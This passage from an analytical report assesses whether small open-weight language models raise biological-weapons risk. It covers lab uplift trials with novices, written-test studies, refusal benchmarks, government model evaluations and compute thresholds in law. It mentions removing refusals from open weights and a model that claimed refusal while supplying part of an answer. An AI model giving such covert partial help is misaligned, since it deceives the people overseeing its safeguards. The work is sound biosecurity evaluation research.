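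Those models are no longer a useful baseline. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a science newsletter, reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that since January the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months. By that estimate, the best open models at the start of 2026 matched closed models from around September 2025, two months after OpenAI first treated one of its models as High. The estimate covers general ability and uses a generous definition of catching up, so it doesn't show that any open model has reached High in biology, but it does make it unsafe to assume that none has.

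Frontier models have also overtaken human experts on biology tests and continue to improve, according to SecureBio's public dashboard. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), all 13 models tested on SecureBio's questions about human pathogens scored between 48.3% and 61%, compared with 31% for experts. When every model beats the experts, beating them no longer helps an assessor tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, specialists who worked with that newer OpenAI model found that it gave even experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, though it still needed human judgement.

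Stronger open models reduce the marginal risk of gpt-oss-120b, because someone looking for help with biology now has better options. They also make it easier to argue that a new release adds little marginal risk, even as the total risk grows. Google's case for Gemma 3 has the same weakness. Wallace and colleagues anticipated this problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

As with Gemma 3, a small model released in 2026 should be compared with the best existing model that runs on the same graphics card, because that is the baseline for a home user. An assessor would have to fine-tune both models, give both a browser, and compare their scores. OpenAI's study provides a method for this, but it made a different comparison and has no result for any model of that size.

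## A laboratory trial with novices, and the dispute over tacit knowledge

OpenAI judged gpt-oss-120b mainly by written tests, and no novices took part, so the evaluation did not measure whether a knowledgeable model helps a beginner do laboratory work. The case for small models depends on whether it does.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes it as the largest and longest trial of how much language models help novices with complex biology in a real laboratory.

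### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet alone. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no teacher.

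The participants attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the group with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks. A difference of one person is well within chance, so the trial found no significant effect.

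That result is less reassuring than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but far fewer people succeeded. They calculate that with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks.

Other measures tended to favor the group with models. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them.

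### What an estimate of 1.4 permits

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given the data and the assumptions of the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

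A ratio of 1 would mean that the language models made no difference. Suppose 20 in 100 beginners can do a task with the internet alone. The estimates then translate into

20 × 0.74 ≈ 15, 20 × 1.42 ≈ 28 and 20 × 2.62 ≈ 52

successes in 100 with a language model. The trial is therefore compatible with a model that hinders a few people, one that does nothing, and one that more than doubles the number who succeed. Hong and colleagues put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. Someone who cites the trial as proof that models don't help is claiming too much, and so is someone who cites 1.4 as an established effect. The most useful part of the estimate is probably its upper end, because it makes a threefold improvement on a typical task unlikely for the models of that summer.

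For the core sequence, the same method gives a ratio of 1.32, although slightly fewer people completed it with models than without. The statistical model uses results from all the tasks to estimate each one, so the nine total successes on the core sequence have little influence on its estimate compared with the better results on other tasks. This is a reasonable way to treat sparse data, but it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to help estimate another.

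Fewer novices succeeded than experts and experienced forecasters had predicted. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet and 27% with models. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. They knew the work best but thought it far easier for a beginner than it was, even without a model, although 17 is a small sample.

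When Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most of those who answered the second survey left their estimate unchanged or raised it. They evidently did not think that the risk of an outbreak depended mainly on whether a novice could succeed in this laboratory.

### Novices on written tests

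Written tests have produced very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without access to frontier models on eight sets of biology problems, all done on paper or a computer. Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, and 47 with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest problems.

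In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with models, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the change in accuracy. Even a 3.5-fold increase is a much larger effect than the 1.42 from the laboratory.

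| Task | Internet only | With models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical virology questions | 5.1 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Questions about human pathogens | 10.4 | 41.3 | 31.0 |
| Biology programming task | 16.7 | 77.8 | – |
| Virology design task, with the key paper supplied | 58.2 | 53.4 | – |

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. But the experts worked without models and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

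The last row matters most for the argument about small models. Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the published paper behind the task, and the models then provided no measurable benefit. They suggest that participants who had the paper only needed to read it, not search for information. If so, the result supports the sceptics' view that a model adds little once a person has the right document. But this was only one task, and some models refused to help with it, which may have hidden a benefit.

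Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49.2%, compared with 25.3% for novices with models. Untrained users evidently don't make full use of what a model can do, so a developer who tests only the model may overestimate what a beginner would get from it.

Earlier studies of written tasks had similar results but were small. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 trials, in which novices planning the acquisition of a biological weapon did notably better with Claude, but criticise such studies for having as few as eight to ten participants. For written tasks, the newer results have superseded the view, set out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), that models did not meaningfully add to what the internet already offered someone planning an attack.

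### How both results can hold

The two studies used models of the same generation, so differences between the models can't explain much of the gap, but differences between the comparison groups explain some of it. Zhang's novices could rarely answer the questions using only the internet, which left plenty of room for improvement. In the laboratory, more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or a model, and no aid could have raised that success rate by a factor of more than 1.8. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and a video of someone handling cells shows things that a written answer leaves out.

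A written question also helps the novice, because an expert has already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms. At the bench, a beginner has to see that something has gone wrong, guess which details matter and put them into words. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded a picture, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues gave everyone only four hours of training in using models, and think more proficient users might have achieved more.

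Neither explanation shows how many people failed because they lacked manual skill and how many because the model's help was inadequate. To find out, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their team, from SecureBio and the research institute RAND, looked at one task with a planning stage that participants could complete on a computer before touching any equipment.

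Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 77 people with models as passing the planning stage, because the correct materials were among those they had asked for. Only 12 went on to finish the task, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. When Rodriguez and colleagues counted what people actually did in their last attempt, only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The success rate among people with a sound plan was therefore

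12 / 29 ≈ 41%, rather than 12 / 56 ≈ 21%.

Of the 60 people who requested any materials, 31 ended with a faulty plan and 17 had a sound plan but did not finish. Some of the 31 would no doubt have failed at the lab work too, but bad advice looks at least as important as poor technique on this task. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, is quoted in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

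Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes, and they expect a new trial to find a larger effect. Their finding is about the quality of the models' advice, which can improve without beginners succeeding much more often. Parry's forecasters, who did not have this analysis, expected 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial. No such repeat appears to have been published.

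### Whether tacit knowledge protects

Before the trial, people already disagreed about whether tacit knowledge keeps biological weapons out of reach of most people who might want them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, uses the history of weapons programmes to argue that it does. A Soviet institute sent a plant in Kazakhstan detailed instructions and samples for a weapon it had designed, and the plant still took five years to produce it. The staff overcame the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took another three years.

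She argues that some skill belongs to a person, some to a team and some to the way an organisation works, so no written account can contain it all. A beginner also can't tell when a model's advice is wrong, a point well supported by the trial and by Zhang's study. In that study, novices who used models and said they were completely certain were right only about 45% of the time. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* similarly argues that people learn laboratory skills from a mentor, not from text.

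On the other side, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. Their main historical example is a Norwegian terrorist without scientific training who taught himself to make a bomb from online sources. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, they consider his work more complex than the manipulations needed to work with animal viruses. They also held long conversations with three 2024 models and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for a difficult step in recovering a virus.

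Their evidence has obvious gaps. The bomb-maker is a single success, and nobody knows how many people tried something similar and gave up. He also had no language model, so his case suggests that a determined person can learn from text and practice, but not that a model makes the difference. The conversations show what a model can tell people who know what to ask. Brent and McKelvey did not have beginners follow the advice, and few of Hong's novices completed the core tasks when they tried to follow advice from newer models.

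The abstract of a June 2025 version, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, went further and said that assessments "mistakenly assume" that making such weapons requires tacit knowledge at all. The trial doesn't settle that claim, but it does count against the assumption that a beginner can simply be talked through the work.

The disagreement is partly about what "tacit knowledge" means. Brent and McKelvey divide it into separate capabilities and argue that a model can put much of each into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that this counts only the part that was never very tacit. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, more usefully divide it by how long a skill takes to learn. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes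 years of experience. They think assessors treat all these skills as if they were as hard as the hardest one.

The trial partly supports this division. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet most participants managed it alone within eight weeks. Completing all three core tasks proved much harder. Jia and colleagues also point to the many thousands of students who learn laboratory skills every year, but unlike a lone misuser, those students have teachers.

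The two sides are also considering different projects. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence concerns states that wanted a weapon they could produce in quantity, store and deliver, and she stresses that an agent in a dish is not yet a weapon. Jia and colleagues consider the simplest route to causing harm, which they think takes only basic skills. Both could be right about their own case. For judging a model, the dispute depends on how much of the simplest route a beginner can complete alone, and the trial covers only part of it. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, but they allowed only eight weeks, and a patient person could take longer.

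Even if practical skill is the main barrier today, it may not remain so. In 2024, Li and colleagues defended their WMDP questions by arguing that automation and outsourced laboratory work could weaken obstacles other than knowledge, which would make knowledge matter more.

### Two inferences for small models

The trial used only frontier models from three companies. There seems to be no published trial in which novices worked in a laboratory with a small open-weight model, so any conclusion about small models is an inference.

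The most knowledgeable models of mid-2025 gave beginners little measurable help, so small models from the same period, which know much less, would probably help them less still. They might even hinder beginners, since gpt-oss-20b answers factual questions wrongly more often than the larger gpt-oss-120b, and plausible wrong answers held many participants back.

This conclusion is less secure for newer small models. Participants received the necessary information for the planning stage that Rodriguez and colleagues examined, so they needed a model more for analysis than for recalling facts. Small models have improved quickly at reasoning, and one from late 2026 could conceivably give better advice on that stage than a frontier model did in 2025, though nobody has reported testing this.

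The other inference is that a lack of knowledge is weak protection if knowledge is not the obstacle. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that a lack of practical skill stops people, then the beginner's inexperience provides the protection, whatever model they use, and that protection is gone when the user is a trained biologist. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from models than novices do, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this in their data, but they could check it on only one task, and all their participants were close to beginners.

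If Brent and McKelvey are instead right that good written guidance is enough, a model's knowledge matters more, but the open-book tests showed that a small model can take much of that guidance from documents. On either view, an assessor should not rely mainly on the number of facts in the parameters. That number matters most in the narrower case where neither the user nor the model can find the right documents.

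Repeating the trial with an added group that uses a small model with retrieval would help show whether a frontier model's extra knowledge makes a difference to beginners. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors puts its cost at $1.9 million and writes that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. Sample size would be a problem, because if 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone and the true ratio of success rates is 1.42, a trial would need around 1,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. Measuring progress through the steps, or success at a single easier task, would take far fewer people. About 200 per group would be enough to detect a rise from 55% to 69%, like the one for growing cells.

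The same post proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from individual releases, because a company can tighten the safeguards on a closed model if a later trial shows the need. That plan fails for an open-weight model, whose parameters are already public after release. The trial has to come before the release, or the developer has to rely on a trial of a model at least as capable.

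## What public bodies and independent evaluators concluded

A laboratory trial before every open-weight release would cost more than most developers would pay, so outside assessors rely on cheaper tests. They have mainly tested the most capable open models, which are far too large to run on a home computer, so their conclusions about small models are mostly indirect.

### Biology in the official assessments

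Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed existing evidence on general-purpose AI in *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead of testing models. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, they found that models can write laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, which lowers the barriers to making biological and chemical weapons. They remained substantially uncertain about how much this adds to real-world risk, because practical obstacles remain.

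Another summary, IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, relays the warning that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. This warning concerns control over a model, so it applies equally to small and large ones. AAP's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, adds that several companies strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Developers of open-weight models can't rely on such safeguards because users can remove them.

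The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, ran its own tests of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes two benchmarks that bear on biology. On FrontierScience, which includes olympiad problems in biology and chemistry, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 scored 79.0%, each with a standard error of about 3 points. On GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and GPT-5.5 95.5%. The best open models are evidently close to the best closed ones in general science, but neither benchmark covers hazardous knowledge.

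The other part is a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the US models, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI notes that this test measures compliance and detail, not accuracy. A long, confident wrong answer therefore counts against a model as much as a correct one.

CAISI picks models for their capability and hasn't studied size in these assessments. Its closest comparison is in its May 2026 evaluation of the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini to compare costs. Both models scored 74% on FrontierScience, while on GPQA Diamond the mini model scored 87% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90%. OpenAI has not published the mini model's size, so these results are weak evidence about models that fit on a home graphics card.

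### Eighteen models, four of them small

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, chose models partly by size for its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It tested 18 models available by July 10, 2025. Thirteen were open, with between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters, and four of those had fewer than 30 billion.

The laboratory sorted risks into three zones. Green-zone models are suitable for routine release, yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled release, and development or release of red-zone models should stop. The laboratory tested whether models could find errors in biology protocols and answer separate sets of questions that require hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry. No model reached the red zone, but the laboratory could not rule out that most belonged in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. It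 wanted more detailed study before making a stronger claim.

That verdict is more cautious than Google's on Gemma 3, but it doesn't show whether the concern applies to small models. Only four of the 18 models were small, so "most" could be true without including any of them. The verdict is also that a risk couldn't be ruled out, which is different from finding one.

The general scores in the same document are more informative about size. The table gives a selection.

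| Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2 | 48.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54.4 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.3 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, not thinking | 44.9 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 57.6 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024, closed) | 50.0 | 65.6 |

Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, the larger model scores far higher on both exams. But Qwen3 8B roughly matches a Llama model fifty times its size when it reasons before answering. When it answers directly, it does no better on MMLU-Pro than the previous generation's 7-billion-parameter model, so the improvement on that exam came from reasoning. This is what one would expect if small models have become better at thinking without storing many more facts. An assessor who tested Qwen3 8B with its thinking mode off would have underestimated its scores by 13 to 17 points.

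### How far open models trail closed ones

Several assessors express the gap between open and closed models in months. They find a closed model with scores similar to the open model's and count back to its release. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* put the lag at less than a year. Later estimates are more precise. The UK figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

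| Assessor | Open model | Subjects tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity, software, science, mathematics | About 6 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cybersecurity tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 |

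None of these figures measures a lag in biology. AISI warns, with good reason, that its results cannot be used to infer other capabilities. A model attacking a simulated network can run a command, read the error and try again within seconds, whereas a mistake in a laboratory may take days to show. Hacking also takes place in text, which language models handle best. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that did better than GLM-5.2, but their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber capabilities.

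CAISI's overall figure includes science but gives it limited weight. Its method, borrowed from the statistics of school exams, assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fits these numbers to all the results at once, with equal weight for each of the subjects, and converts ability to a rating on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro received 800 and GPT-5.5 received 1,260. The gap of 460 points corresponds to

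10^(460/400) ≈ 14

times the odds, so on a task where DeepSeek has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

GPT-5.5 led by only 5 or 6 points on the two science tests, compared with 34 points on a private programming test and 39 on a set of hacking challenges. The lag in general science may therefore be shorter than eight months. It could be longer for obscure facts in biology, but nobody has published a figure.

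These estimates also concern the largest open models. Shanghai AI Lab's scores allow a rough comparison for a small one. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, released in April 2025, beat OpenAI's five-month-old version of GPT-4o on both exams in the table above. But GPT-4o was no longer OpenAI's best model by then, and both exams reward reasoning. Qwen3 8B would probably have looked years behind on a test of plain recall.

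### Which models refuse

SecureBio has tested a far larger group of models for a different property, whether they refuse dangerous questions about biology. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) covered 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts. Models should refuse 398 of them when a member of the public asks, and answer the other 144, which are harmless. Each model received every prompt ten times, without tools or any attempt to bypass its safeguards. Unless the provider's filter had blocked the request, three other language models voted on whether the reply contained what the prompt had asked for.

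SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports refusal rates on dangerous prompts ranging from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It notes that many of the models that refused least were older or smaller. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in its generation, refused 41.1% of the prompts, while the larger ones refused just over 90%. Of the two gpt-oss models, the larger refused 47.1% and the smaller 37.1%.

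Size itself doesn't explain the pattern, though. DeepSeek-V3.1, which refused least of all, has more than 600 billion parameters. GPT-5 refused 73.4% and GPT-5 mini 46.9%, but the still smaller GPT-5 nano refused 59.6%. Marshall and colleagues attribute the difference among the Claude models to Anthropic's decision to put its strongest protections on its most capable models. Other developers may reason the same way, so small models may refuse less partly because their makers assume the models know too little to be dangerous. If that assumption is wrong for a particular model, neither a lack of knowledge nor strong protections will limit its misuse.

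The evidence on small open-weight models is thin, since only one of the open models that Marshall and colleagues list, gpt-oss-20b, has fewer than 30 billion parameters. SecureBio also wrote that even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. Newer open models may do better. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection reports that its own open-weight model, Beam, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure is an average over different categories of harm, so it can't be compared directly with the BioTIER scores.

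A closed model's refusals can also change after release. When SecureBio retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, the model's refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, and nearly all the refusals now came from a filter outside the model. The refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 had fallen by 15 and 12 percentage points, respectively.

DeepSeek-V3.1 alone usually answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and combining six models raised the total only to 388. A new small model that answers everything would therefore answer few prompts that available models refuse. Whether it adds any risk depends on how good its answers are or on who can run it privately.

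### Willing models and knowledgeable ones

Marshall and colleagues do not score the accuracy of the answers. They describe their results as an upper limit on access to information, because a model that answers a dangerous question with slight errors counts the same as one that answers it well. They plan to add a measure of answer quality.

A small example shows why one score can't serve both purposes. Suppose two open-weight models each receive 100 questions. The first answers 95 and gets a fifth of them (19) right, while the second answers only 5 and gets 3 right. A test that counts refusals as mistakes ranks the first model far ahead. But if a user trains both models to stop refusing, and each stays as accurate on the questions it answers, the first gives 20 correct answers and the second gives 60.

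When SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model scored 64.7% on questions about human pathogens. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the same questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. With refusals counted as errors, Opus 4 could not have scored above 10%. Scoring only the answered questions can also mislead, because a model that refuses most questions may answer only the easier ones. The safest procedure is to test a version that doesn't refuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b.

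A model can also refuse a request and still answer part of it. In some of SecureBio's tasks for agents, GPT-5.5 said it could not help and then supplied part of the solution. An assessor who counted only the stated refusals would have overestimated how well the safeguard worked.

A small model is most likely to answer harmful requests readily but inaccurately, so it can look most dangerous on a refusal test and safest on a knowledge test. An assessor needs both results for a closed model. For an open-weight model, accuracy measured without refusals matters much more, and the measurement should include what the model can do with documents and after further training.

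### What a compute threshold counts

Lawmakers have mostly used a measure that requires no test at all, which is the amount of computation that went into training. A standard estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

because for each token, training does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Gemma 3 27B, this gives

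6 × 27 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10^24.

The training-compute thresholds in EU, California and New York law exempt practically every small model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Training Gemma 3 27B took less than a quarter of that. Google would have had to train it on about 62 trillion tokens to cross even the EU threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26, more than forty times Gemma's total.

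The next table applies the formula to other models. For mixture-of-experts models, it uses the active parameters.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 17% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 | 23% |
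| Beam, pretraining only | 23.4 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 365% |

Llama 3.1 405B is well over the European threshold for training computation and Qwen3 8B is well under it, although their science scores from Shanghai AI Lab are nearly the same. Llama probably still knows more obscure facts, so in this case the threshold tracks stored knowledge better than reasoning. Beam complicates even that defence of the threshold. Its 501 billion parameters should give it ample room for facts, but it uses few of them on any one token, and its pretraining took less than a tenth of Llama's computation. Beam's total computation is higher than the table shows, because Reflection followed pretraining with four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips. If each chip averaged 2.6 × 10^14 useful operations a second in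 those weeks, Beam would just reach the threshold.

### What it leaves out

California's law counts fine-tuning towards its computation threshold, but fine-tuning that changes what a small model knows can add very little computation. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 550 billion tokens and then on another 305 million, which increased the total computation by less than 0.1%.

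Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The run by O'Brien and colleagues used about 1/600 of that threshold. Even OpenAI's hypothetical attacker, with a million dollars to spend on gpt-oss-120b, would use only about a quarter of the original training budget. The rule spares hospitals and small companies heavy paperwork when they adapt a model, but it also exempts almost everyone who specialises a small model in biology.

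Retrieval adds nothing to the total because it involves no training. The longer reasoning that raised Qwen3 8B's scores also adds nothing, because the user's computer does that work while generating each answer.

Google trained the Gemma 3 models, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B, partly by distillation, using the outputs of larger models. The formula counts the computation used to train the small model but not the computation used to train the larger one. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, tried to address this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That threshold is more than ten times the estimated cost of training gpt-oss-20b from scratch, so the clause would have missed most small models too.

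### The case for a threshold

A compute threshold still has advantages. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and a regulator can check it against chip records and electricity bills. Nobody has to publish dangerous test questions, and a developer can't lower the figure by training a model to refuse. The threshold also confines expensive duties to a few companies that can afford them, whereas a rule covering every small model would impose the same duties on universities and thousands of people who adapt models for harmless purposes.

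The evidence on small models supports using the threshold as a first filter. Factual recall rises with model size, and even the much more knowledgeable models of mid-2025 gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. If regulators can fund only a few thorough assessments a year, it is sensible to assess the largest new models. Small models below the threshold may well match today's large ones later, but by then assessors should know more about the effects of that capability.

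This defence works only if models below the threshold are treated as a lower priority for examination and don't come to be seen as safe. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a proposal from a European think tank, would instead base decisions about open-weight release on demonstrated safety and the risks of each context. This suits the problem better because it could account for a small model's knowledge of one field or its skill with documents. It would also cost more, and developers would need agreed tests, which hardly exist yet for models of this size.

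European law sets a threshold for systemic risk, but the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. To use that power on a small open-weight model, the Commission would need to know how accurately the model answers once it has stopped refusing and been given the relevant papers. Neither CAISI's biology test nor BioTIER measures this accuracy.
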